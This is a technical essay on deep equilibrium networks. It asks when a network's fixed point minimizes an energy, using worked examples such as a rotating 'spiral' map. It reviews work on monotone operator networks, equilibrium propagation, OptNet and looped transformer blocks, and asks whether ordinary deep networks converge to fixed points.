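With $w = 2$ and $x = 0$, this function has two minima at ±0.957, where $E$ is about −0.16, and a local maximum at 0. The unstable fixed point is at this maximum, so a fixed point of a map with an energy need not be a minimum of that energy. With $w = -2$, the only minimum is at 0, and the full steps of plain iteration overshoot it.

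With two or more numbers, the test has force. The simplest case is the linear map $f(z; x) = Wz + x$, whose Jacobian is $W$ everywhere. If $W$ is symmetric, the energy is

$$E(z) = \tfrac{1}{2}z^\top (I - W) z - x^\top z.$$

Its gradient is $(I - W)z - x$, which is exactly $z - f(z; x)$. If every eigenvalue of $W$ is below 1, $E$ is a bowl and the fixed point $z^*$ is its only minimum. Take

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0.5 \\ 0.5 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad x = (1, 0).$$

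The energy is $\tfrac12 z_1^2 + \tfrac12 z_2^2 - \tfrac12 z_1 z_2 - z_1$, and its minimum is at $(4/3, 2/3)$. Plain iteration is gradient descent on this energy with a step size of 1, and it converges to that minimum.

### A spiral

Now change the sign of one entry:

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -0.5 \\ 0.5 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad x = (1, 0).$$

This matrix turns every vector by 90 degrees and halves its length. The map is a contraction with factor 0.5, so its only fixed point is $(0.8, 0.4)$. Starting from $(0, 0)$, the iteration moves to $(1, 0)$, $(1, 0.5)$, $(0.75, 0.5)$ and $(0.75, 0.375)$, and continues to spiral inwards.

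$W$ isn't symmetric, so the update field is not the gradient of any function. We can also see this by integrating the field around the square from $(0,0)$ to $(1,0)$, $(1,1)$, $(0,1)$ and back. The four sides contribute 0.5, 0, 0 and 0.5, for a total of 1. If the field were the negative gradient of an energy, the energy would fall by 1 over the loop, which is impossible because the loop ends at the state where it began.

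The direction of steepest descent depends on how we scale the axes, but no rescaling gives the spiral an energy that it descends. Suppose the state moves along $-P\,\nabla E$, where $P$ is a symmetric positive-definite matrix that may vary from state to state. At the fixed point the gradient is zero, so differentiating gives $J - I = -PH$, where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $E$. Such a product has only real eigenvalues, so $J$ does too, and the state can follow a curve to a minimum but can't circle it forever. The spiral's $W$ has eigenvalues $\pm 0.5i$, so no choice of $P$ works.

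So what kind of point is $(0.8, 0.4)$? Give each of the two numbers its own cost:

$$\text{cost of } z_1: \ \tfrac12 z_1^2 + \tfrac12 z_1 z_2 - z_1, \qquad \text{cost of } z_2: \ \tfrac12 z_2^2 - \tfrac12 z_1 z_2.$$

Each plain iteration sets each number to the value that minimizes its own objective, given the current value of the other. At $(0.8, 0.4)$, changing one number alone can't lower that number's objective, so the point is a Nash equilibrium. The product $z_1 z_2$ raises one objective and lowers the other, so the fixed point doesn't minimize any shared objective.

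### Monotone operator networks

The networks of Winston and Kolter have the same structure as the spiral on a larger scale. Their update map is $\sigma(Wz + Ux + b)$, where the activation function $\sigma$ acts on each number separately. Activation functions turn out to contain small optimization problems of their own. The proximal operator of a convex (bowl-shaped) function $\varphi$ takes a number $v$ and returns

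$$\text{prox}_\varphi(v) = \arg\min_z \ \tfrac12 (z - v)^2 + \varphi(z),$$

a compromise between staying close to $v$ and making $\varphi$ small. The rectifier $\max(0, v)$ is one example. It returns the non-negative number closest to $v$, which corresponds to a $\varphi$ that is zero for non-negative numbers and infinite for negative ones. Combettes and Pesquet (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Structures Solving Variational Inequalities*, showed that an activation function is a proximal operator whenever it never decreases, has slope at most 1, and is zero at zero. This covers $\tanh$ and most of the other standard choices. In this sense nearly every unit of nearly every network already solves an optimization problem with one unknown, and only the connections between units can decide whether the problems add up to one.

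At the minimum that defines the proximal operator, the slope is zero, so $z - v + \varphi'(z) = 0$. Substituting $v = Wz + Ux + b$ gives a condition for the fixed point of the whole network:

$$(I - W)z - (Ux + b) + \varphi'(z) = 0.$$

(Where $\varphi$ has a kink or an edge, a set of slopes replaces $\varphi'$.) If $W$ is symmetric, the left side is the gradient of

$$E(z) = \tfrac12 z^\top (I - W) z - (Ux + b)^\top z + \sum_i \varphi(z_i),$$

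and the network has an energy. Its Jacobian usually isn't symmetric, because $\sigma$ multiplies each row of $W$ by a different slope, but here a rescaling $P$ does repair the mismatch.

If $W$ isn't symmetric, the equation still makes sense without an energy. Winston and Kolter guarantee a solution through a weaker property called monotonicity. A field $F$ is strongly monotone with margin $m > 0$ if

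$$\big(F(u) - F(v)\big)^\top (u - v) \ \ge\ m\,\|u - v\|^2 \quad \text{for all } u, v.$$

When the state is a single number, this means that $F$ rises with slope at least $m$. $F$ has at most one zero, because if it is zero at both $u$ and $v$, the left side is zero, so $u = v$. The argument still holds after adding $\varphi'$, because the slope of a convex function never decreases. The gradient of a convex function is always monotone, but some monotone fields are not gradients. In the spiral, $(I - W)z$ has margin 1, because the rotating part moves the state at right angles and adds nothing to the product.

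To keep the margin throughout training, Winston and Kolter build the weights from two unconstrained matrices $A$ and $B$:

$$W = (1 - m) I - A^\top A + B - B^\top.$$

A matrix $W$ has margin $m$ if and only if it has this form. The term $B - B^\top$ is antisymmetric, meaning that entries mirrored across the diagonal have opposite signs, and it makes the state rotate. Setting $m = 1$, $A = 0$ and a single entry of $B$ to −0.5 gives the spiral. $W$ is symmetric only if $B - B^\top$ is zero, and nothing in the design pushes training toward that.

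The solvers work without an energy function. The simplest one takes damped steps of size $\alpha$ and converges if $\alpha \le 2m/L^2$, where $L$ is the largest factor by which $I - W$ can stretch a vector. For the one-number example with $w = -2$, the limit is 2/3, so a step size of 1/2 is small enough but 1 is not. On a trained image model, steps larger than 0.125 failed, so Winston and Kolter instead used Peaceman–Rachford splitting, which converges for any positive step size but requires inverting a matrix. Their network, with about 172,000 parameters, scored 74.0% on CIFAR-10, compared with 58.9% for the best neural ODE of that size. Ordinary DEQs of similar structure diverged within a few epochs, even with the monotone weights that guarantee a unique fixed point, because they still used Broyden's method to find it.

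The design is still in use. *Quantization Robustness of Monotone Operator Equilibrium Networks* (2026) also defines the network's output as the zero of a sum of two monotone operators.

### A claimed equivalence that needs symmetry

Revay, Wang and Manchester (2020), in *Lipschitz-Bounded Equilibrium Networks*, widen this family of networks by giving each unit a positive weight. They collect the weights $\lambda_i$ in a diagonal matrix $\Lambda$ and require that

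$$2\Lambda - \Lambda W - W^\top \Lambda$$

be positive definite for some choice of $\Lambda$. Equal weights bring back the condition of Winston and Kolter. The extra freedom matters most for one-way connections. If unit 2 influences unit 1 with strength $a$, unit 1 influences nothing, and unit 2 influences itself with strength $d$, the older condition demands $a^2 < 4(1 - d)$, whereas the new one only demands $d < 1$.

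Their main aim was robustness. A Lipschitz bound of $\gamma$ means the output can change by at most $\gamma$ times as much as the input. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, a network with a bound of 1 misclassified 2.36% of images, against 2.08% for an unconstrained equilibrium network. When an adversary could alter each image by a distance of up to 5, the error rates were 19.4% for the bounded network and 48.75% for the unconstrained one.

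The same paper also contains a stronger claim about optimization. Proposition 2 states that, under the condition above, finding the fixed point is equivalent to minimizing the strongly convex function

$$\big(\tfrac12 (I - W)z - Ux - b\big)^\top \Lambda z + \sum_i \lambda_i\,\varphi(z_i).$$

The spiral is a counterexample. With $\Lambda = I$, the required matrix is $2I$, which is positive definite. If the activation is the identity, then $\varphi = 0$. For this $W$ the product $z^\top W z$ is zero for every $z$, so the objective reduces to $\tfrac12 z_1^2 + \tfrac12 z_2^2 - z_1$. Its minimum is at $(1, 0)$, which isn't a fixed point because the network maps it to $(1, 0.5)$. The rectifier gives the same result because none of the values involved are negative. Changing the weights in $\Lambda$ doesn't help. The minimum would move to the fixed point $(0.8, 0.4)$ only if the second unit's weight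 were minus the first's, and the weights have to be positive.

The error is treating $(I - W)z - Ux - b$ as the gradient of the quadratic part. A quadratic form depends only on the symmetric part of its matrix, because the antisymmetric part cancels. The proposition is correct if we also assume that $\Lambda W$ is symmetric, meaning $\lambda_i W_{ij} = \lambda_j W_{ji}$ for every pair of units. The paper builds $W$ using a free antisymmetric matrix $S$, so this assumption means setting $S = 0$. Without it, the objective describes a different network, in which the symmetric part of $\Lambda W$ replaces $\Lambda W$.

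Revay and colleagues use this proposition to prove that a unique fixed point exists, but the result still holds without it. They also prove it by showing that all trajectories of a continuous-time version of the network converge toward one another, which does not require an energy function.

Two years earlier, Combettes and Pesquet had already shown that when a network repeats a group of layers indefinitely, its limit solves a variational inequality under suitable conditions. In its basic form, a solution is a state $z$ at which $F(z)^\top (y - z) \ge 0$ for every allowed state $y$. When $F$ is the gradient of a convex function, $z$ minimizes that function over the allowed states. Otherwise $z$ is still an equilibrium, such as the standoff in the spiral. They state that in general their inequality doesn't come from a minimization problem, but note an exception for groups of two layers in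 which the second weight matrix is the transpose of the first.

### Building the energy in

Xie, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Optimization Induced Deep Equilibrium Networks*, turn that kind of exception into a design, which they call OptEq. The update map uses the same matrix twice:

$$f(z; x) = W^\top \sigma(Wz + Ux + b).$$

Its Jacobian is $W^\top D W$, where $D$ is a diagonal matrix of the slopes of $\sigma$. This is symmetric for any $W$ at all, so the map always passes the test. Write $\psi(z)$ for the sum over units of $\tilde\sigma(Wz + Ux + b)$, where $\tilde\sigma$ is the antiderivative of $\sigma$. The gradient of $\psi$ is $f$, so the energy is

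$$E(z) = \tfrac12 \|z\|^2 - \psi(z).$$

If $W$ never lengthens a vector and the slopes of $\sigma$ lie between 0 and 1, $E$ is convex and every fixed point minimizes it. Xie and colleagues state this result using a second function, $\varphi(z) = \psi^*(z) - \tfrac12\|z\|^2$, where $\psi^*(z)$ is the largest value of $z^\top y - \psi(y)$ over all $y$. The whole layer is the proximal operator of $\varphi$, and $\varphi$ has the same minimizers as $E$.

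An explicit objective lets a designer predictably change what the network computes, because adding a term to the objective amounts to appending a layer. When Xie and colleagues penalized the sum of absolute values of the state, raising the penalty's strength from 0.01 to 0.5 reduced the average size of the state from above 5 to 0.34. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 peaked at 87.7% at an intermediate strength.

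A single layer of this kind is limited, so they also compose several, with each layer moving the state only a fraction $\alpha$ of the way. Here the exact result starts to break down. The Jacobian of a composition is a product of symmetric matrices, and such a product generally isn't symmetric. To look for an objective anyway, Xie and colleagues place the states after each of the $L$ layers in one long vector $\tilde z$ and show that the equilibrium satisfies

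$$\nabla \Phi(\tilde z) + (I - P)\tilde z = 0,$$

where $\Phi$ is convex and $P$ moves each block of the vector one place along, with the last block returning to the front. For two layers, $P$ swaps two blocks and is symmetric. The extra term is then the gradient of half the squared distance between the two blocks, and the equilibrium solves a true convex problem. For three or more layers, $P$ is a cycle and isn't symmetric. The left side is no longer the gradient of anything. Xie and colleagues write that one can still "loosely" treat the equilibrium as a minimizer, but the extra term contains a rotation, just as the spiral does.

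This affects their own results, since the CIFAR-10 networks have five layers. An exact objective returns in the limit where $\alpha$ goes to zero. At $\alpha = 0.01$, however, accuracy without added penalties was 58.4%, compared with 87.4% at $\alpha = 0.8$. (The networks ran for only 20 iterations, which may be too few for such small steps.)

Xie and colleagues also prove that any feedforward network can be rewritten, with a wider state, so that each layer has the form $W^\top\sigma(Wz + \dots)$. After suitable scaling, each layer then takes one proximal step on a convex function. But the function differs from layer to layer, so the network as a whole doesn't necessarily minimize any of them.

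### Energy and cost

Some networks start from the energy and derive the dynamics from it. Scellier and Bengio (2017), in *Equilibrium Propagation*, use a version of the energy that John Hopfield introduced for neural networks in the 1980s:

$$E(u) = \sum_i \big(\tfrac12 u_i^2 - b_i r_i\big) - \sum_{i < j} W_{ij}\, r_i r_j,$$

where $u_i$ is the state of unit $i$, $r_i$ is the value of its activation function at that state, $b_i$ is a learned offset, and $W_{ij} = W_{ji}$. The input units stay fixed while all others follow $du/dt = -\partial E/\partial u$. The energy falls at a rate equal to the squared speed of the state, so it stops falling only when the state stops moving. The output units then hold the prediction.

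Training minimizes a second function, the cost $C$, which is half the squared distance between the output units and the correct answer. During prediction, the state minimizes $E$ without using the correct answer, whether the weights are random or trained. Training changes the weights, and so the shape of $E$, until states with low $E$ also have low $C$.

Equilibrium propagation does this without a separate backward pass. The network first settles freely. Then it settles again on $E + \beta C$, where $\beta$ is a small number, so that the output units feel a slight pull toward the correct answer. Each weight changes in proportion to

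$$\frac{1}{\beta}\Big(r_i^{(\beta)} r_j^{(\beta)} - r_i^{(0)} r_j^{(0)}\Big),$$

which compares the second resting state, marked $(\beta)$, with the first, marked $(0)$. As $\beta$ goes to zero, this becomes exact gradient descent on the cost of the free resting state. Networks with one to three hidden layers reached zero training error on MNIST and between 2% and 3% error on new images.

The method depends on the Jacobian of the update field being symmetric. The pull spreads through the network according to the inverse of this Jacobian, $J_g = J - I$, whereas the true gradient needs the inverse of its transpose. Laborieux and Zenke show that in an asymmetric network the error signal is $J_g^{-1} J_g^\top \delta$, where $\delta$ is the correct signal. In the spiral, the error signal is rotated 53 degrees from $\delta$.

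To reduce the problem, they train with a penalty on asymmetry, the average over random vectors $\epsilon$ of

$$\|J_g\,\epsilon\|^2 - \epsilon^\top J_g^2\,\epsilon.$$

This equals twice the sum of the squared entries of the antisymmetric part of $J_g$, so it is zero exactly when the Jacobian is symmetric at that state. For the spiral it is 1. With the penalty, asymmetric networks came close to symmetric ones on a version of ImageNet with 32×32-pixel images. The same quantity could measure how far a trained DEQ is from having an energy. However, a value of zero at the fixed points would not prove that an energy exists, because the test requires symmetry at every state.

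### Optimization by construction

Amos and Kolter (2017), in *OptNet*, avoid the question by defining a layer's output as the solution of an optimization problem, namely the quadratic program

$$\min_z \ \tfrac12 z^\top Q z + q^\top z \quad \text{subject to} \quad Az = b, \quad Gz \le h.$$

The parameters $Q$, $q$, $A$, $b$, $G$ and $h$ can be learned weights or depend on the previous layer. A solver finds the minimum, and implicit differentiation gives the gradients, as in a DEQ. The equations to differentiate are the conditions that hold at the optimum. The constraints are satisfied there, and the gradient of the objective plus a linear combination of the constraint gradients equals zero. The coefficients in that combination are extra unknowns called multipliers, and the multiplier of an inequality is zero unless the inequality holds with equality at the solution.

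In their best-known experiment, Amos and Kolter trained such a network on pairs of unsolved and solved 4-by-4 Sudoku puzzles. The network was not given the rules, but it learned them as constraints and solved new puzzles.

OptNet also reveals a limit of the symmetry test. With only the equality constraints, the solution minimizes

$$\tfrac12 z^\top Q z + q^\top z + \nu^\top (Az - b)$$

over $z$ but maximizes it over the multipliers $\nu$. A simple procedure that moves $z$ downhill and $\nu$ uphill has a Jacobian whose off-diagonal blocks are $-A^\top$ and $A$, with opposite signs, as in the spiral. (Amos and Kolter use a faster method.) The combined state $(z, \nu)$ fails the test even though $z$ ends up at the solution of an optimization problem.

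We can read the spiral this way too. If $z_2$ always equaled its target of $0.5 z_1$, then $z_1$ would move straight downhill on $0.625 z_1^2 - z_1$, whose minimum is at 0.8. Failing the test therefore rules out an energy for the whole state, but one part of the state may still minimize something while the rest computes values it needs.

### Objectives that always exist

A quick reply to all of this is that every fixed point minimizes something. The squared residual

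$$R(z) = \tfrac12 \|f(z; x) - z\|^2$$

is never negative, and it is zero exactly at the fixed points. If the map is a contraction, plain iteration also lowers it at every step. The same is true of the distance to $z^*$. In the spiral, both the residual and the distance halve each time.

These statements hold for any map with a fixed point, or for any contraction, whatever the weights. For example, let $h(x)$ be any function, even a table of random answers, and define $f(z; x) = h(x)$. This map does not depend on $z$, so it is a contraction with factor 0, and its output minimizes $\tfrac12\|z - h(x)\|^2$. Every possible output is the optimum of some objective of this kind, so we can't use the existence of such an objective to distinguish a trained network from an untrained one, or a good answer from a bad one. Nor does the squared residual distinguish stable fixed points from unstable ones.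 In the $\tanh$ example with $w = 2$ and $x = 0$, it is zero at all three fixed points. And we have to know $z^*$ already to write down the distance to it.

More elaborate constructions can be just as cheap. Scurria (2026), in *Backpropagation as Physical Relaxation*, writes a feedforward network as a fixed point and notes that its update field has no ordinary energy, because the connections run one way. He then makes two copies of the state, $p$ and $q$, and defines

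$$E(p, q) = (p - q)^\top g\!\left(\frac{p + q}{2}\right) + C,$$

where $C$ is the cost at the midpoint. One copy climbs this function while the other descends it. For his purpose this works well, since the difference between the copies comes to hold exactly the gradients that backpropagation computes. But the first term accepts any update field, so the fact that a network has an energy of this kind tells us nothing about the network.

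Unlike these substitutes, a strict energy still predicts where the network settles when one of its variables is held fixed. In the symmetric example, the minimum is at $(4/3, 2/3)$. If $z_2$ is held at 0, the update for $z_1$ becomes $z_1 = 1$, so the network settles there. Minimizing the energy with $z_2 = 0$ also gives 1, whereas minimizing the original squared residual gives 0.8 and minimizing the distance to the old fixed point gives 1.33. One could write a new residual for the altered network, but the energy works unchanged. It ranks states that the network never visits on its own, and that ranking stays correct when a variable is held fixed.

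Even so, a strict energy can exist for reasons unrelated to learning. A single-layer OptEq has one before training starts, because its weight matrix appears twice. Training determines the shape of that energy, so finding out which states a network has learned to favour requires examining the shape.

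## Do ordinary deep networks approximate fixed points?

Ordinary deep networks aren't designed to reach a fixed point. Their layers have separate weights, each layer runs once, and the output is whatever the last layer produces. People often describe these networks as converging, usually because later layers change the hidden state less than earlier ones do. That description treats three claims as one: later layers change the state little, all the layers act as roughly one repeated map, and repeating that map further would bring the state to a limit.

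Small relative changes between layers are weak evidence that a network is approaching a fixed point. Suppose the state starts at 1 and every layer adds 1. The tenth layer changes the state by 10%, and the hundredth by 1%. But even though the layers are identical, they have no fixed point, because $z = z + 1$ has no solution, and the state grows without limit as layers are added.

A state can also approach a limit without a repeated map. Let layer $l$ add $2^{-l}$ to a state that starts at 0. The state approaches 1, but no layer has a fixed point, since each one adds a positive number. Adding 0.3 to the state partway through moves the limit to 1.3. The state settles because the additions shrink, not because the layers pull it toward 1. Approximating a fixed point requires both a single map and convergence when that map repeats.

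The view of depth as refinement dates from 2016 and 2017, when several groups suggested that successive blocks in residual image classifiers improve one estimate instead of building new features at every level. Refinement in this sense does not require the blocks to apply the same map or the estimates to converge.

### The fixed point that every network has

In a trivial sense every feedforward network does compute a fixed point, as the stacked state vector in *Deep Equilibrium Models* showed. El Ghaoui, Gu and colleagues (2019), in *Implicit Deep Learning*, work this out for the general form

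$$z = \phi(Az + Bx), \qquad \hat y = Cz + Dx,$$

where $z$ holds all the activations, $x$ is the input, $\hat y$ is the prediction and $\phi$ applies the activation functions. They show how to write fully connected, convolutional, residual and recurrent networks this way. *Contraction-Based Methods for Stable Identification and Robust Machine Learning* (2021) gives the same rewriting for a feedforward network.

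Two layers with one unit each are enough to see how it works:

$$a = \max(0, 2x), \qquad b = \max(0, 5a - 4).$$

With $x = 1$, the forward pass gives $a = 2$ and then $b = 6$. Now treat the pair as a single state and update both numbers at once:

$$F(a, b; x) = \big(\max(0, 2x),\ \max(0, 5a - 4)\big).$$

From $(0, 0)$, plain iteration gives $(2, 0)$, then $(2, 6)$, and then stays there. From $(100, -7)$, it gives $(2, 496)$ and then $(2, 6)$. Iteration reaches this fixed point within two steps from any start, because the first step sets $a$ to 2 and the second uses that value to compute $b$.

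The Jacobian at the fixed point is

$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 5 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

This matrix is strictly triangular: all entries on the diagonal and on one side of it are zero. (El Ghaoui and colleagues list the last layer first, so their nonzero entries are above the diagonal.) Both its eigenvalues are zero, and its square is the zero matrix. With $L$ layers, the $L$-th power is zero, because each step moves an error one layer further along until it leaves the vector. Plain iteration therefore finds the exact solution in at most $L$ steps, whatever the weights. El Ghaoui and colleagues point out that solving the equation by substitution, one layer after another, is the ordinary forward pass.

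We can even make $F$ a contraction by changing units. If we measure $b$ in units of ten and define the distance between two states as the larger of the differences in their two coordinates, $F$ shrinks every distance by at least half.

So the stacked network has a unique, stable fixed point that plain iteration reaches from any starting point. This is true even with random weights, but it doesn't describe a real forward pass, which runs each layer only once. The stacked system corrects a disturbance because it keeps recomputing every layer from the input. If we change $a$ from 2 to 3 in a real forward pass after the first layer has run, the output is 11 instead of 6, and no later step corrects it.

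### What later layers contribute

The more interesting version of the claim is about the ordinary hidden state as it passes from layer to layer. In a transformer, each layer adds a contribution to this state:

$$h_{l+1} = h_l + c_l.$$

The contribution $c_l$ is the sum of the outputs of an attention sublayer, which moves information between tokens, and a small network that processes each token separately. If the state were a fixed point of the layer, $c_l$ would be zero.

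In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025), Csordás, Manning and Potts measured the size of $c_l$ relative to $h_l$ in Llama 3.1 70B, an 80-layer language model, on ten school mathematics questions from the GSM8K dataset. The relative contribution was fairly steady in the first half of the network, dropped sharply near the middle and rose again in the last few layers.

Part of the decline occurs because the state grows as the sublayers add to it. Each sublayer normalizes its input, so before training all of them produce outputs of about the same size, and these outputs shrink relative to the state. If all 80 layers added vectors of equal length in random directions, the last vector would be only about 11% as long as the state. Training could compensate with larger weights in later layers, but weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, discourages that. This decline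 is gradual, however, so it doesn't explain the sharp drop in the middle.

The direction of the contributions changes at the same place. For much of the first half, they point partly against the existing state, which suggests that the layers are erasing information. After the middle, they point partly along it, strengthening what is already there. The state therefore keeps changing by growing longer, though its direction might be settling. Because the sublayers normalize their inputs, direction may be what matters. But the direction can settle without any fixed point, as it does when every layer adds the same vector.

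Csordás and colleagues also skipped one layer at a time and recorded how much the contributions of later layers changed. This tests whether the layers act as one repeated map. If they did, layer 70 would receive the same state whether layer 5 or layer 60 was skipped, because in both cases the map would have run one time fewer. In Llama, skipping a layer in the first half strongly changes what later layers do, while skipping one in the second half changes it much less, so the network as a whole is not one map repeated 80 times.

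The late layers were about as important for the model's predictions as the early ones, which suggests that the second half of the network is not a repeated map that has almost converged. If it were, the state would already be close to its final value, and leaving out a late layer would barely affect the output. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the late layers make important but mostly independent adjustments to the prediction for the current token. When the researchers skipped late layers only at earlier positions in the text, the computations at later positions hardly changed.

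Results from the logit lens look more like convergence, but they don't establish it. The logit lens applies a model's final readout to the state at an intermediate layer, which gives the prediction the model would make if it stopped there. From about the middle of Llama onward, these early predictions move steadily closer to the final one, and their five most likely tokens overlap more and more with the final five. Because the comparison uses the last layer as its standard, the gap has to reach zero there, even in a network whose answer would change completely with one more layer.

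### Running a block again

A direct test is to run a block of layers more than once. If the block's output is a fixed point of the block, a second pass returns the same output and the model's answers don't change. Two groups tried this in 2026 on language models without changing the models' weights.

*Inner Loop Inference for Pretrained Transformers* (Lys, Gripon and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google, on WinoGrande, which requires working out what a pronoun refers to. For every possible block of consecutive layers, the paper tested a version of the model that ran that block three times. The unmodified model scored 68.75%. Every looped version scored lower, and some fell almost to chance.

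Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Looped Transformers*, found much the same in the Qwen3 family of models. In the 0.6-billion-parameter version, running a block of middle layers four times lowered the average score on six tasks by 10.21 percentage points. Perplexity on Lambada, the long-passage word-prediction test, rose from about 13 to 1,054. In the 1.7-billion-parameter version, six passes lowered the average on 16 tasks from 55.6% to 37.9%. (One table lists a gain of 0.51 points for two plain passes, but another table gives the same figure for damped steps.)

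These failures show that the state leaving a block is usually not a fixed point of that block, but repeating the block might still converge. In the one-number example $\tanh(0.5z + 1)$, one pass from 0 gives 0.762, and further passes converge to 0.895. A next layer trained to take 0.762 as input might handle 0.895 badly, even though the iteration converged.

Chen and colleagues conclude that the block is not a contraction. The strongest evidence, they say, is that Anderson acceleration, which works well on contractions, gave the worst result of all their methods, 18 points below simple damped steps. But this is again a benchmark score, and a solver that found a fixed point exactly could also score badly if later layers couldn't use the resulting state. The fixed-point residual after each pass would be much better evidence.

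In a mixture-of-experts model, a layer sends each token to a few of many small subnetworks, called experts. Chen and colleagues report that when they looped a whole block, slight changes in the state sent tokens to different experts on each pass. The block's output jumps wherever the choice of expert changes. The argument that the limit of an iteration must be a fixed point can therefore fail here, because it assumes a continuous map.

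### One step toward a set endpoint

Chen and colleagues explain the failures by treating a block as one step of a differential equation. Write $g$ for the block and $x$ for the state that enters it. Then

$$g(x) = x + 1 \cdot \big(g(x) - x\big),$$

which has the form of an Euler step. Euler's method approximates the solution of a differential equation by moving in a straight line at the current rate of change for a short time. Here the equation is $dx/dt = g(x) - x$, and the step covers one unit of time. On this reading, the original network approximates the state at time 1, and the later layers expect that state. Running the block $K$ times takes the state on to time $K$, which is too far.

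Their remedy is to take $K$ smaller steps that together still cover one unit of time:

$$x_{k+1} = \Big(1 - \frac{1}{K}\Big) x_k + \frac{1}{K}\, g(x_k).$$

These damped substeps head for a different place from plain repetition. With $g(z) = \tanh(0.5z + 1)$ and a start at 0, the two procedures give:

| Passes | Plain repetition | Damped substeps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.762 | 0.762 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.606 |
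| 4 | 0.895 | 0.558 |
| Limit | 0.895 | 0.52 |

Plain repetition converges to the fixed point, but the substeps converge to the differential equation's state at time 1, when that state is still changing. Using more substeps approximates this state more accurately, but the computation still stops at time 1. So even if the network's layers do act as Euler steps, it doesn't follow that the network approximates a fixed point.

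There are also reasons to doubt the interpretation itself. The identity above holds for any function $g$, so being able to write a block as an Euler step is not evidence about how the block behaves. Training also fitted the later layers to the output of the single large step, 0.762 in the example, rather than to the exact endpoint of 0.52. Solving the differential equation more accurately therefore moves the input to those layers away from what they received in training.

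This happens in a toy network that Chen and colleagues use as an illustration. Its ordinary error was 0.015. Plain repetition raised the error to 2.88 with two passes and 335 with eight. Substeps raised it much less, to 0.36 with two passes and 1.04 with eight.

In the language models, substeps sometimes helped slightly. Chen and colleagues tried middle blocks of different sizes in the 28-layer Qwen3-1.7B, with two half-steps each:

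| Layers in the block | Change in 16-task average (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| 1 | +0.18 |
| 2 | +0.06 |
| 3 | +0.21 |
| 4 | +0.55 |
| 6 | −0.82 |
| 12 | −0.63 |
| 28 | −27.73 |

The gain of 0.55 points is too small to trust, since Chen and colleagues warn that this set of tasks can't reliably detect differences below one point. In two other experiments, they found blocks that gained 0.92 and 1.33 points on the 16 tasks but lost 1.38 and 1.21 points on MMLU, a much larger set of exam questions. The loss of 27.73 points is large enough to be reliable. A DEQ at its equilibrium can apply its whole update map again without any effect, whereas Qwen3's performance collapses even when the repetition uses half-steps.

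They also report larger gains, up to 2.64 points on one benchmark. Of 45 combinations of model and benchmark, 27 improved by more than 0.3 points and 12 changed by less than that. They describe the method as untuned, but their list of settings gives the best configuration for each combination, and the choice of layers varies between benchmarks for the same model. A test on a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model is more convincing, because they fixed the block before scoring anything. All eight accuracy scores rose, by 0.19 to 1.14 points.

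Lys and colleagues obtained similarly small effects by averaging. Their most reliable method replaces the state after $t$ passes with the average of all the states so far, starting with the one from the ordinary forward pass. This is also a form of damping, because each pass moves the average only a fraction $1/(t+1)$ of the way toward the block's newest output. The first pass moves it halfway and the second a third of the way.

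With this method, Gemma 2 2B rose from 68.75% to 69.53% on WinoGrande, with an error margin of about 1.3 points on each score. The researchers had also used WinoGrande to choose which layers to loop. Across the two Gemma models tested, 10 of 12 scores rose, but most of the gains were well inside the margins. On Llama 3 8B, three of five scores fell. Both versions of a model answer the same questions, so the margins probably overstate the uncertainty about their difference. Random noise of the same size as the loop's changes did worse than the averaging methods, which suggests that the extra passes add some useful information. But an average that stays close to the ordinary state would limit the damage from almost any block, so these results provide little evidence about convergence.

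If a block followed a smooth differential equation, more accurate solvers should work at least as well as simple substeps. Chen and colleagues tried three standard ones on the four-layer block of Qwen3-1.7B, and all three scored between 0.65 and 0.92 points lower. They conclude that the block doesn't behave like a smooth differential equation in practice. A simpler explanation for why damping helps is that small steps keep the state near the values that later layers received in training.

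Comparing whole networks gives better evidence that deeper networks take finer steps toward a set endpoint. Csordás and colleagues trained linear maps to predict the states of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model from those of a shallower 1.5-billion-parameter one. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, so the halfway layer of one model corresponded to that of the other. If extra layers were further iterations toward a limit, the deeper model should pass through the shallower model's states early and then change little. Instead, it seems to spread a similar computation over more layers. The two models have different weights and widths, so the comparison is only suggestive.

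A theorem sometimes appears to close the gap between such stepping and convergence. Fein-Ashley (2025), in *Flowing Through Layers*, proves that transformer layers approach the solution of a differential equation as their number $N$ grows. The proof assumes that the layers follow

$$x_{n+1} = x_n + \frac{1}{N} f(x_n),$$

with the same $f$ at every layer. It thus assumes the repeated map that would need demonstrating, as well as a step size that shrinks as the network gets deeper. Ordinary transformers have different weights in each layer and add each contribution at full size.

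The paper also says that disturbances die out exponentially across layers if $f$ satisfies a further condition with a negative constant $\lambda$. But the total time is always 1, so the paper's bound guarantees only that a disturbance shrinks to $e^{\lambda}$ times its original size over the whole network. With $\lambda = -1$, about 37% of it can remain at the end, however many layers the network has, because extra layers shorten the steps without giving the state more time to settle.

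### A reported plateau

Haggi-Mani and Rish (2026) report in *Rank Collapse, Fixed Points, and the Renormalization Group Structure* that a small trained network reaches a fixed point partway through, stays there for several layers (a "fixed-point plateau"), and leaves it in the last layer.

The network has six residual blocks and no attention. It trains on random sequences of 16 symbols, in which each symbol depends on the one before. Some symbols are masked (replaced with a vector of zeros), and the network has to predict them.

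To compare neighbouring layers, Haggi-Mani and Rish use centred kernel alignment. Let $H$ be a table with one row for each token's state. Subtract the average row to get $H_c$, and form

$$K = H_c H_c^\top,$$

which contains the inner product of every pair of centred states. The similarity of two layers is the inner product of their two matrices $K$, divided by the product of the matrices' sizes. The drift is 1 minus that similarity. For sequences with long-range correlations, the six drifts were 0.074, 0.560, 0.004, 0.003, 0.001 and 0.383. The three values near zero are the plateau.

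A drift of zero means that the states have kept the same arrangement relative to one another, though they may all have moved. A layer can add the same vector to every state and still have zero drift, because the calculation subtracts the average. It can also rotate all the states together, since that preserves their inner products, or double them all, since the division cancels the change in scale. For example, the map $z + v$, with $v$ any nonzero vector, has zero drift but no fixed point.

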